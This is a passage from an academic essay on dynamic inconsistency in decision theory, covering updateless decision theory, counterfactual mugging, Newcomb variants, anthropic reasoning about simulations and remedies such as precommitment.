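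The time of the scan can even determine whether a CDT agent ever wants to pay. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent will favour two-boxing at every moment of its life. Similarly, if the predictor in counterfactual mugging scanned the agent at birth, a CDT agent would always favour refusing. It would have no earlier plan to pay that it could break, although an EDT agent would still change its mind on learning that the coin landed tails.

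### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed a decision rule that requires no explicit updating, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). He asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI that can read its own source code, and to consider what would follow if that code returned one output or another for a given input. abramdemski and JoshuaFox explain that the subject is important for AI safety because a dynamically inconsistent system has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

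Let U be utility, o the observation the agent has made, and E an expected value calculated from the agent's prior credences, those it held before observing anything. An EDT agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[U | the agent does a, and observes o]

In the original version of UDT, called UDT 1.0, it chooses the action a that maximises

E[U | the agent's response to o is a]

In counterfactual mugging, the observation o is the news that the coin landed tails. The EDT formula uses o to rule out heads, so it gives −100 for paying and 0 for refusing. UDT 1.0 uses o only to identify which response the agent is choosing. Heads therefore keeps its even chance, and on heads the predictor rewards an agent that would pay on tails. This makes paying worth 4,950 and refusing worth 0.

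Dai writes the problem as a short computer program in which an AI starts with $100. An AI that would pay ends up with nothing if it loses the toss and $10,100 if it wins, for an average of $5,050. An AI that would refuse always ends up with $100.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy can assign a different action to every observation. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI must state the probability that the ball will be red, and more accurate forecasts score higher. The policy with the highest expected score is to state the fraction of red balls among those still in the urn, which is ½ before the first draw and 4/9 before the second if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updates would state the same probabilities.

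The two ways of choosing give the same result here, as they would for the umbrella owner, because a forecast made after one sequence of balls doesn't affect the score after another. Dai points out that an agent can ignore possibilities that its output doesn't affect, without setting their probabilities to zero.

### Matching answers to heads and tails

Dai later found a flaw in UDT 1.0, which abramdemski and JoshuaFox illustrate with another coin toss. Someone shows the agent how the coin landed and lets it choose $10 or $20. A simulation shows what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and if the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

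Suppose the agent sees heads and has credence r that it would choose $10 on tails. If it doesn't treat its choice on heads as evidence about its choice on tails, choosing $10 is worth 10r and choosing $20 is worth 20 × (1 − r). It prefers $10 if r is above two-thirds. The same reasoning applies if it sees tails, so an agent that expects itself to choose $10 may do so on both heads and tails.

UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing a whole policy. The agent finds the policy π that maximises

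E[U | the agent's policy is π]

and then carries out the action that π assigns to its observation. Saying $10 both times is worth $10, saying $20 both times is worth $20, and giving different answers is worth nothing. The agent therefore says $20 whichever way the coin lands. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out this version as a calculation that the agent can do before it receives any input. After that, it only has to remember the best policy and look up its response.

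The same rule can require an agent to carry out a costly threat. abramdemski and JoshuaFox imagine that Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft costs Alice $20 and hunting Bob down costs her another $50, and that Bob would steal with probability 0.02 if she would retaliate and 0.9 if she wouldn't. A policy of retaliating then has an expected cost of 0.02 × $70 = $1.40, compared with 0.9 × $20 = $18 for a policy of letting him go. But once Bob has stolen, retaliating costs Alice another $50 and gains her nothing. Standard game theory excludes such threats by requiring a plan to remain best at every point the players might reach. UDT doesn't require this, so Alice retaliates if she follows UDT.

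### Choosing a policy while still conditioning

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that an agent that chooses policies instead of actions must also stop conditioning on its observation to solve the problem.

They draw each decision problem as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and add a node for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind the agent's act is its policy, which they call its decision rule. The mechanism behind a forecast depends on this rule.

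Suppose the agent in counterfactual mugging compares policies after conditioning on tails. A policy of paying on tails gives it −100 and a policy of refusing gives it 0, the same values as for the two acts. The policy still affects what the predictor would have done after heads, but the agent now assigns heads probability zero.

Besides disregarding the news that the coin landed tails, an EDT agent has to evaluate its decision rule rather than the act of paying. The predictor asks for money only on tails, so if the agent supposes that it pays, it also supposes that the coin landed tails. If it supposes instead that its rule says to pay on tails, the coin could have landed either way.

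MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection" for this reason. They also show that CDT and EDT can still disagree when agents ignore their observations. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies, neither player observes anything before choosing. An updateless EDT agent cooperates, but an updateless CDT agent defects because choosing its own decision rule doesn't physically cause its copy to have that rule. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless CDT agent pays only if its decision rule counts as a cause of the forecast. If it considers only what it could change after the scan, it still values refusing $50 more than paying.

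### A deal the agent never foresaw

Nesov's agent never committed itself to paying, so it needs a reason to act as though it had. In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, the agent has a reason to act as though it had committed to taking one box, because if it takes one box, it finds that it was in effect committed to doing so all along, and it gets the million. The same reasoning seems to support refusing the mugger, because an agent that refuses finds that it was never committed to paying and keeps its $100. It can agree that being disposed to refuse would have cost it $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but deny that this matters now.

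A reader of Nesov's post tries to show that the heads outcome does matter by imagining that the coin landed heads. The predictor tells the agent that it will get nothing because it would have refused to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the kind that pays. Another reader replies that the coin has actually landed tails already, so paying can't help bring about the better result.

A stronger argument for paying starts before the predictor appears. An agent choosing a general method for making decisions can compare the options by its present credences. A method that leads to paying does better across the deals the agent might meet later, including ones it hasn't imagined. If the agent adopts this method now, it will still be using it when a predictor asks for money, so paying will seem best then too.

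Someone who would refuse to pay can accept this for future deals, since even a CDT agent would adopt such a method for predictors that haven't scanned it yet. But this doesn't help with a deal that was already under way when the agent first considered the question. A defender of paying might allow the agent to refuse a few such deals, as a learner makes a few mistakes before settling on a good rule, as long as it doesn't keep refusing forever. But Nesov's agent faces only one deal, so a defender who allows this nearly concedes that the agent may refuse.

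A defender of paying can add that every agent has a history before the request. Evolution, experience or a programmer shaped how it reasons, and may have prepared it for deals it never considered. An agent without such a history would have no basis for deciding anything. This explains why a well-designed agent might pay, but an agent that cares only about its own money can still ask why it should follow its design when doing so costs $100.

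Uncertainty about the right standard could give the agent a practical reason to pay. It might think that the ex ante standard may be correct, in which case paying gains $4,950, and that otherwise paying loses $100. If it can compare amounts across the two standards, it should pay if its credence in the ex ante standard is above about 2 per cent. This may be good advice for someone who meets the predictor, but it doesn't settle which standard is correct. The argument would also be harder to act on if the agent had to give up a hand on tails and heads would have saved its life.

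In a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 richer, while one that always refuses gets nothing. If the agent treats its responses to the two results as independent, conditioning on the actual result leads it to refuse whichever way the coin lands. This is a strong reason to consider what one would have done after the other result.

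It is a weaker reason to pay Nesov's predictor. In the variant, an agent that expects to respond to both results in the same way can take its payment as evidence that it will actually receive $10,000. It can therefore pay for its own benefit, just as an EDT agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The same agent can still refuse in counterfactual mugging, where paying would benefit it only in the branch that didn't happen.

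### Which prior the agent should use

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* is about where the probability of one half in the ex ante calculation comes from. The agent may never have thought about the coin before hearing that it had landed tails, so the calculation uses the credences of an imagined earlier self that knew about the deal but not the result. If that earlier self had also known enough physics to predict Nesov's deterministic coin, it would have been certain of tails and planned to refuse.

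The prior doesn't have to be exactly one half. Paying is better if heads has a prior probability above 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. It matters more which predictors the agent's prior includes. A reader of Nesov's post imagines one called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, these are the values of its policies:

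pay Omega on tails = (1 − p) × 4,950

refuse = p × 10,000

Refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. An agent that updates can disregard No-mega once it has met Omega, but an updateless agent must still use its prior probability of meeting each. Other readers replied that a predictor that rewards people for being willing to pay is just as easy to imagine. If the agent has no more reason to expect one than the other, their effects roughly cancel out and the choice depends on Omega's offer.

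So it matters when an agent becomes updateless. A UDT agent will refuse to pay if its programmer built it after learning that the coin landed tails and included that information in its prior, but it will pay if she built it before she knew the result. UDT specifies how to choose a policy given a prior, but not how much information the prior should contain.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for $100. If it had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can give odd and even equal credence, which again makes paying worth an expected $4,950, even though a digit of pi, unlike a coin toss, couldn't have turned out differently.

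*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains why an agent might pay anyway. Suppose an AI can't calculate the millionth digit but can write a program that can. The AI has to decide now whether the program should pay if the predictor asks, which amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI would accept the bet, it should write a program that pays. The program must pay even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An AI that wants to keep to such plans therefore seems to need a fixed prior over mathematical claims, including claims it later proves false.

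It may also be unclear what the predictor is forecasting. If the digit is odd, the predictor must work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. This is easy when the agent is told whether the digit is odd or even, because the predictor can run the agent's program with "even" as the input. It is harder when the agent calculates the digit itself. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, the predictor edits the program, replacing the true result of the calculation with the false one.

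A commenter on that post objects that the answer then depends on how the predictor makes the edit, so there is no objective fact about what the agent would have done. The problem is easier to see if the predictor asks what the agent would do if 1 were even. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* similarly objects that an agent that checks an odd digit will find it odd, so there may be no answer to what the agent would do if it found the digit even. The predictor could suppose that the agent's check malfunctioned, but then the agent might have to doubt its own calculations.

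Dai draws a different lesson in a comment on the pi version. If the predictor tests agents by editing their programs, an agent that calculates an even digit can't tell whether the digit is even or the predictor has edited its program, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

The same reply is available with an ordinary coin, as it was with Newcomb's open boxes. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by telling a simulated agent that the coin landed tails, and runs one simulation on heads and none on tails. An agent that hears "tails" can then give equal credence to being the real agent after tails and the simulated one after heads. If it is real, paying costs $100. If it is simulated, paying causes the real agent to receive $10,000. As long as it cares about the real agent's money, a CDT agent calculates

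value of paying = ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950

This is the original ex ante value. The agent pays without being updateless, because it can no longer infer from the news that the coin landed tails.

Cooper and colleagues examine the limits of this approach. In Newcomb's problem, if a CDT agent gives equal credence to being real and being simulated, it expects one-boxing to yield ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. What the agent's credences should be is harder to say when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent. If it doesn't, it fills the closed box at random, so its forecasts are right 75 per cent of the time.

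On the halfing view, the agent should give equal credence to the predictor having run a simulation and not having run one, so it has a one-quarter chance of being the simulation. On the thirding view, it should give more credence to possibilities that contain more copies of it, which makes this chance one-third. With $1,000 in the open box, a CDT agent takes only the closed box on either view. If the open box holds $400,000 instead, one-boxing is better ex ante, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. CDT with thirding still favours one-boxing, by about $67,000, but CDT with halfing favours two-boxing by $50,000.

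Piccione and Rubinstein showed that CDT combined with a general form of thirding is compatible with the best ex ante policy when all predictions come from exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to many cases without literal copies. In one, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ on each of two occasions, as she would if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That would make six simulations, so Dorothea can assign a probability of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

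This method can also leave an agent with a bad policy. Suppose the predictor in a counterfactual mugging asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads. On heads, the predictor runs two simulations and gives the real agent the $100 only if both pay. With thirding, an agent that hears "tails" has a two-thirds chance of being one of the simulations. If it expects its counterparts to pay, paying is worth ⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 101 = $33, so it pays. If it expects them to refuse, paying could lose $101 and gain nothing, so it refuses. A CDT agent could settle on either policy, but refusing is better because paying loses 50 cents on average.

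The results of Cooper and colleagues guarantee only that the best ex ante policy is among those the agent could settle on. They also require that the forecast, or whatever else depends on the agent's policy, change smoothly as the policy changes. If the forecast can jump, there are cases where no reasonable way of assigning credences to being a simulation makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

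## How to tell which source is at work, and whether the line holds

To find out why an agent abandoned a plan, it helps to imagine restoring its earlier credences and utilities one at a time. If it would carry out the plan with its earlier credences and present utilities, a change in credence led it to abandon the plan. If it would do so with its earlier utilities and present credences, a change in utilities did.

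This swap test applies only to broken plans. The umbrella owner planned for a dry forecast, so she is still following her plan when she hears one and leaves her umbrella at home. The later self must also compare whole policies, because part of a plan's value may come from possibilities that the later self has ruled out.

| Case | With its earlier credences | With its earlier utilities | What restores the plan |
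|---|---|---|---|
| Discounter on day 10 | Takes the $100 | Waits for the $150 | Utilities |
| Nobleman at sixty | Gives to the right | Gives nothing to the right | Utilities |
| Cake eater with β = 0.6 | Takes the cake | Takes the fruit | Utilities |
| Hitchhiker in the city, EDT | Pays | Refuses | Credences |
| Hitchhiker in the city, CDT | Refuses | Refuses | Neither |
| Central bank in January, CDT | Chooses 4% inflation | Chooses 4% inflation | Neither |
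| Newcomb's closed box, CDT | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Neither |
| Open boxes, large one full, EDT | Leaves the $1,000 | Takes the $1,000 | Credences |
| Open boxes, large one full, CDT | Takes the $1,000 | Takes the $1,000 | Neither |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails, EDT | Pays | Refuses | Credences |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails, CDT | Refuses | Refuses | Neither |

### When neither swap restores the plan

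Restoring a CDT agent's earlier credence doesn't change its choice in Newcomb's problem, because it takes both boxes however likely it thinks the closed one is to be full. The difference from earlier is that the prediction has now been made.

One could call this a change of credence, since the agent used to believe that the forecast was still to come. Philosophers call such beliefs self-locating, because they are about where the believer is in time. If the swap included them, the CDT agent would again want to bind itself to taking one box. But the discounter would then switch columns too, since he would wait if he believed on day 10 that it was day 0. So a test that restores these beliefs can't separate discounting from learning. It seems better to leave them out and accept a third source of inconsistency, a change in what the agent can affect.

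In counterfactual mugging, the CDT agent has learned that the coin landed tails and can no longer influence the scan. Knowing the result, it would refuse to pay even if the scan were still to come, so it would pay only if it didn't know the result and could still influence the scan.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses Arif Ahmed's two-stage version of Newcomb's problem, in which only the agent's control changes. The open box is empty, and the closed one holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing inside the closed box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

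| Plan | Payoff if the forecast was one box | Payoff if the forecast was both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The first plan does worse than the last in both columns, and the third does worse than the second. A CDT agent choosing a whole plan would therefore avoid betting that the forecast was right. Yet when it is time to bet, the agent is almost certain that the forecast was right, so it bets that it was. Its preferences about money have not changed, and it has learned nothing relevant.

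Schwarz attributes the mismatch to the agent's lack of control over its later acts, and denies that the agent reverses a preference. If it expects to take one box, it already prefers to bet that the forecast was right. It would also like to have taken both boxes and bet the other way, but it has that wish at both stages. This defence doesn't easily extend to the original Newcomb problem, where a CDT agent ranks the same two commitments in opposite orders before and after the forecast.

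### Choices depend only on a product

The table assumes that each agent's credences and utilities are known. An observer who sees only choices can't fill it in, because expected utility multiplies the two. Let P(s) be the agent's credence in a state of the world s, and u(s) the utility of some act in that state. Now replace P with any other credences P′ that give every state some probability, and rescale the utilities to compensate:

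P′(s) × [P(s) / P′(s)] × u(s) = P(s) × u(s)

After the dry forecast, the umbrella owner's credence in rain fell from 0.38 to 0.1. Someone could say instead that it stayed at 0.38, but that she now cares roughly a quarter as much as before about what happens to her in the rain and roughly 45 per cent more about what happens in dry weather. Every product of credence and utility would be the same under both descriptions, and so would every choice. Carrying the umbrella would still be worth 7 and leaving it behind 9.

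Economists call utilities that vary in this way state-dependent, and they are sometimes plausible. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers. Suppose she is indifferent between winning $1 if he recovers and winning $1 if he doesn't. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery would be one half. If it is worth twice as much when he recovers, her credence is one third.

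Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2017) describes a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the operation has an even chance of success, but he would enjoy money only half as much without her, so he bets as if the chance were two thirds. His bets look ordinary, and you couldn't tell from their pattern that they differ from his beliefs. Baccelli concludes that choices alone support only one firm claim about beliefs, which is that if what happens in an event affects an agent's choices, the agent gives that event a probability above zero.

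The products may be enough to predict choices among the same options. But the swap test requires knowing each factor separately, because it involves working out what the agent would do if one factor changed and the other didn't.

One reply is that the objection concerns what observers can find out. The surgeon has a definite credence even if nobody can infer it from his bets. This reply won't satisfy economists who treat credences as mere parameters in a model of choice, but it is enough for thought experiments that stipulate what the agent believes.

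Tsakas also shows how to infer a person's credence about one thing from their choices about another. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial, and his wife knows only that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She cares whether he recovers but, given the outcome, not which he received. Bets on the drug that count only if he recovers therefore measure her credence that he got the drug, given that he recovers, however much she values money in that case. Bets that count only if he stays paralysed likewise measure her credence that he got the drug, given that he stays paralysed.

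Say these credences are ¾ and ⅓. If r is her overall credence in recovery, they must average to the known chance of ½:

¾ × r + ⅓ × (1 − r) = ½

So r is 0.4. Her credence in recovery given the placebo, which is what she would have believed without the trial, is then ¼ × 0.4 / ½ = 0.2. The method replaces the assumption that she values money equally in both cases with the more plausible one that she doesn't care about the drug itself. It also assumes she thinks the drug makes a difference, since otherwise the two bets would give the same answer.

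A simpler remedy, which Strack and Taubinsky also used, is to choose stakes whose value doesn't vary. Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, notes that a bet paying $10 if hyperinflation occurs is a poor measure of how likely someone thinks hyperinflation is, because the $10 would buy so little. He suggests imagining a prize such as a happy planet appearing far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. Even this prize becomes ambiguous when the question is whether one is in a simulation, because the planet could appear inside the simulation or outside it. An agent that thinks it may be the predictor's simulation would face the same difficulty.

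Agents that don't maximise expected utility may be easier to study. Mononen finds in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that these agents' choices often determine their credences and utilities separately. The agents in the table do maximise expected utility, so we need evidence beyond their choices to tell the two apart.

### Whether the agent has stopped caring about heads

After tails, the EDT agent in counterfactual mugging assigns probability zero to heads, so it ignores the $10,000. It would also ignore the money if it still assigned heads a probability of one half but no longer cared what happened there. Described that way, the agent's preferences have changed, and restoring its earlier utilities would restore the plan.

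A reader of a blog post by DiGiovanni describes one kind of agent as not caring about the other branch once it sees tails. DiGiovanni himself attributes such reversals to evidence. Like Hedden, he treats a person at two times as two decision-makers, and he thinks they mostly share their values but know different things. When a defender of updateless choice says that leaving the $1,000 in the open-box problem is the policy that makes the most money, he answers that this is true only by the earlier self's credences, which the later self no longer holds.

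We can't tell from an agent's bets which description is right. Baccelli distinguishes events that an agent thinks impossible from events in which nothing matters to it. His example is an expert who believes a politician will win an election, but thinks this would be so disastrous that no winnings would matter to her afterwards. She never bets on him, so a stranger who copied her bets would be badly misled. Likewise, after the coin lands tails, the agent has no use for a bet on heads, however large the prize. The drug-trial method fails too, because bets that count only if the coin landed heads are worthless to the agent on either description.

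It works better to ask the agent directly how the coin landed and whether it would choose $10,000 over nothing if it were certain of heads. If it would take the money, it still values what happens after heads, and its refusal comes from its credence. Baccelli discusses a similar method from the economists Karni and Schmeidler, who ask people to compare outcomes under stipulated probabilities. Baccelli argues that no complete solution can rely on actual choices alone.

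In Nesov's case, the source is plainly an updated belief, since the agent would gladly take the $10,000 if it saw heads. Someone who says the agent stopped caring about the heads outcome must add that it would have cared if the coin had landed heads. Its caring would then follow the evidence exactly as a credence does, so it is simpler to say that its credence changed, though simplicity doesn't prove the other description false.

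### Probabilities as degrees of caring

This reply assumes that a credence and a degree of caring are different things. Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, questions that assumption in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. He asks what the weights in an expected utility calculation represent. They might be beliefs about which possible world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, or degrees to which worlds are real. Dai leans towards a fourth answer, that all possible worlds are real and the weights are how much the agent cares about each.

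Dai's reason is that the weights seem arbitrary on every account, and he finds arbitrary values less troubling than arbitrary beliefs. Before any evidence, the weights should represent complete ignorance, but any particular assignment contains some information. For example, giving more weight to simpler worlds requires choosing a language to describe them, and which worlds are simple depends on the language.

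If he is right, the claim that the agent in counterfactual mugging keeps its values needs revising. Before the toss, the agent cares equally about the heads worlds and the tails worlds. A UDT agent keeps these weights after seeing tails, and pays. An agent that conditions on tails moves all its weight to the tails worlds. On this reading, it has stopped caring about the heads worlds, and it abandons its plan because of this change in preferences.

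If the umbrella owner conditions on the forecast, she changes what she cares about too. This does no harm, because she would make the same choice with her evening weights. Dai therefore treats updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations.

A commenter objects that if weights on possible worlds are a matter of caring, people might as well care only about worlds where everything goes as they wish. Dai replies that people don't have such values, and asks whether someone convinced that all possible worlds were real would start putting all his money into lottery tickets. Dai's reply explains why people don't choose the convenient weights, but it doesn't show that someone who did would be mistaken. Matolcsi is drawn to the opposite view, because a man who gives a 50 per cent probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room seems to have made an error and not merely to have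 unusual tastes.

Even on Dai's reading, the two agents' weights changed for different reasons. The agent in counterfactual mugging changed its weights by conditioning on seeing tails, while the discounter's weights changed even though he had observed nothing relevant to his choice. We can therefore still distinguish learning from other changes, but the claim that learning doesn't change values is true only if credences aren't themselves values.

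### When learning changes what someone values

Learning might also change utilities in the ordinary sense. Despite its name, Spohn's "belief-induced preference change" is something milder, a change in what someone wants as a means. In his example, a man has an even chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he is ill and −2 if he is healthy, while going untreated is worth −10 if he is ill and 2 if he is healthy. Without more information he should choose treatment, which is worth 0 on average, against −4 for going untreated. If a test shows that he is healthy, he will decline treatment, but his utilities for the four outcomes will not have changed.

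The test costs almost nothing and has a 50 per cent chance of giving a definite answer, so taking it is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. Spohn uses the same numbers for a man who must catch a train that leaves at either 8 or 11. Going to the station early corresponds to treatment. If he doesn't write down the two times, there is a 50 per cent chance that by morning he will have forgotten one of them and become certain of the other. Spohn gives both stories the same pattern of changing credences, yet it is sensible to take the test, which brings about the change, and to write down the times, which prevents it.

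The two stories may differ in a probability that this pattern omits. A test result is evidence about the disease, but which time the man forgets presumably doesn't depend on when the train leaves. If so, not writing the times down is worth ¼ × (−4) + ¾ × 0 = −1.

The example also shows a limit of the swap test. Suppose the man plans to go early, forgets the 8 o'clock train and goes late. Giving him back his earlier credences would restore the plan, but he has learned nothing, and nobody acted on a forecast of what he would do. So when restoring an agent's earlier credences restores the plan, we still need to check whether the agent conditioned on evidence or lost track of it.

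Learning can also cause a real preference change. Suppose the nobleman reads the accounts of a neighbouring estate and afterwards no longer wants to give his land away. If he always wanted the peasants to be well fed, and the accounts convinced him that owning land would leave them in debt, then only his credences changed. But if reading about so much hunger hardened him, and he now cares less whether they eat, then the information changed his utilities, and he would return to the plan only if he regained his earlier ones.

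Moral learning is harder to classify. Suppose an argument persuades him that landowners are entitled to keep what they inherit. If he always wanted to do what is just and had credences about what justice requires, only those credences changed. If there are no facts about justice to learn, the argument changed his utilities. The swap test can't settle which description is right, because to apply it we must already know whether justice is something he values or something he has beliefs about.

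Parfit's remark about growing wiser suggests that foresight provides a partial check. If Hedden's nobleman regarded the change he foresees as learning, he couldn't remain a fervent leftist in the meantime. An unforeseen change passes this check but may still corrupt his values. It would help to know what he would have said at twenty if someone had shown him the argument and asked what he wanted done with the land.

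### A hitchhiker who also discounts

Both sources can affect the same person. Suppose a traveller who follows EDT also discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1. On day 0 a caravan leader offers to take her from an oasis to a city, arriving on day 10. Being there is worth $30 to her that day. Passengers must pay $100 on arrival, and they get $96 back on day 11. The leader takes only people he predicts will pay, and his errors are rare enough to leave out of the figures below.

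As before, each dollar stands for one unit of enjoyment on the day it arrives, and she cannot save or borrow. In day-10 dollars, the $96 is worth $88 by her day-0 weights and $48 by her day-10 weights. The table shows how much better or worse paying is for her than refusing.

| | Day-0 weights | Day-10 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Credences at the oasis | 30 − 100 + 88 = 18 | 30 − 100 + 48 = −22 |
| Credences in the city | −100 + 88 = −12 | −100 + 48 = −52 |

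Suppose an agent plans to pay, but refuses when she arrives. She would pay only if both her earlier credences and her earlier utilities were restored, not just one of them. So when restoring either one alone doesn't work, it is worth trying both together before concluding that the agent's control has changed. For the CDT agent facing Newcomb's closed box, restoring both still doesn't bring back the original plan.

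Between the oasis and the city, the advantage of paying falls by 70. Learning accounts for 30 of this, because she no longer counts the value of the ride once she has had it. The shift in her weights accounts for the other 40. Either change alone would have broken the plan. If the ride were worth $80 to her instead of $30, restoring her earlier credences would make paying better by 28, even with her day-10 weights.

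The two contributions add up exactly because she enjoys the ride's benefit on the day she pays. Suppose instead that the benefit is worth $36 and comes on day 11. Learning then removes 33 by her day-0 weights but only 18 by her day-10 weights, so its share of the total fall of 73 depends on which change one calculates first.

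## Why the two sources call for different remedies

The caravan passenger who discounts hyperbolically needs both exponential discounting and updateless choice to get her ride. With exponential discounting alone, she would still refuse to pay after the ride. With updateless choice alone, she would still give the refund too little weight on day 10. In either case, the leader would leave her at the oasis.

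An agent whose inconsistency has a single source needs only the remedy for that source. The table shows what happens when each of four agents adopts one remedy and changes nothing else. "Fixed utilities" means the agent keeps using the utilities it had when it planned.

| Remedy | Discounter | Hedden's nobleman | Hitchhiker | EDT agent with open boxes, large one full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting | Waits for the $150 | Makes both gifts | Gets no ride | Takes both boxes |
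| Consistent planning | Takes the $100 but refuses bad trades | Makes both gifts | Gets no ride | Takes both boxes |
| Avoiding information | Takes the $100 | Makes both gifts | Can't avoid seeing the city | Leaves the $1,000 if it doesn't look |
| Precommitment | Waits for the $150 | Gives to the left only | Gets the ride | Leaves the $1,000 |
| Updateless choice | Takes the $100 | Makes both gifts | Gets the ride | Leaves the $1,000 |
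| Fixed utilities | Waits for the $150 | Gives to the left only | Gets no ride | Takes both boxes |

### Discounting, foresight and ignorance

Exponential discounting prevents the reversal for the man waiting for his $150 because it keeps the relative weights of day 10 and day 11 constant. It doesn't prevent the hitchhiker's, because her rescue and payment fall on the same day and a discount factor shrinks both options equally. If the city is a day away and δ is 0.9, then in the desert paying is worth 890,109 and refusing 9,000, compared with 989,010 and 10,000 without discounting. When she arrives, paying is still worth 999,000 and refusing 1,000,000, so she still prefers to refuse.

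A consistent planner treats the later self's choice as fixed and chooses the best action given that choice. This helps the discounter, who refuses the trader who would have turned his $100 into $61. A hitchhiker who works backwards can see that the driver will leave her behind and that a binding arrangement would probably save her, but seeing this doesn't give her a way to make one. The nobleman gains nothing from foresight either, because signing the contract is better for him even if he expects to give to the right later.

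An EDT agent can profit from keeping the lid on the large box because seeing the money would change its mind. The discounter has no new information to avoid because he knew the amounts and dates from the start. The nobleman could avoid people who might convert him, but he would be protecting his utilities from influence rather than refusing evidence.

A present-biased discounter can benefit from not learning something. Suppose a woman with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 chooses between fruit, worth 5, and cake, which gives her 8 units of pleasure on the day and does either 4 or 8 units of harm later, with equal probability. On Monday she wants the fruit for Friday in either case, because the cake's pleasure minus its harm is at most 4. If she knows no more on Friday, she counts the expected harm of 6 as 3.6, values the cake at 4.4, and eats the fruit. If she learns before choosing that the harm is only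 4, she counts it as 2.4, values the cake at 5.6, and eats the cake. On Monday she would therefore rather not find out. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the self who receives the information has the same utilities as the self who judges its value.

### Whose values a commitment serves

Precommitment works regardless of why the later self would stray, because it changes what that self can do or what it gets for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a saver who joins a workplace scheme that moves part of her pay into a retirement fund, with a penalty for withdrawals and a month's notice for leaving. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast and told his crew to ignore his pleas, because he didn't trust any incentive to hold him once he heard the Sirens.

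The notice period keeps the discounter patient without force or a penalty, by making him decide while the reward is still distant. Suppose he had to ask for the $100 at least two days ahead. On day 8 he values it at 33.3 and the $150 at 37.5, so he doesn't ask, and by day 10 it is too late. For a CDT hitchhiker, the notice period would have to begin before the driver's forecast, because a day's delay after the forecast leaves her just as unwilling to pay.

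When the time comes to act, all these agents would like to escape their commitments, but only some would also prefer never to have made them. The table shows the value of each possibility to the later self. The nobleman's commitment is to fund the left and never the right. The central bank's values are gains, so losses are negative.

| Later self | Keeps the commitment | Escapes it at the last moment | Never made it |
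|---|---|---|---|
| Discounter on day 10 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Nobleman at sixty | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Hitchhiker in the city | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Central bank in January | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails | −100 | 0 | 0 |

The hitchhiker can resent the payment and still be glad that she committed to it, because otherwise she would probably be dead. The bank is in a similar position. The discounter and the nobleman would both rather have stayed free, so their commitments only enforce their earlier values.

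In counterfactual mugging, the agent also ends up worse off for having committed itself, but the commitment served values it still holds. It can regard the $100 as a fair stake in a bet it would make again, much as a homeowner whose house never burned down can approve of having bought insurance. The nobleman at sixty can't approve of his commitment in this way, because by his present values it was a bad idea even when he made it.

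### What updateless choice leaves alone

Updateless choice replaces an agent's present credences with its earlier ones and leaves its utilities as they are. Its formulas contain a single utility function U and don't specify whether the nobleman should use his utility function at twenty or at sixty. If he uses his current utilities at each age, he makes both gifts, because neither gift depends on anything he observes. To get any other result, he also has to hold his utilities fixed.

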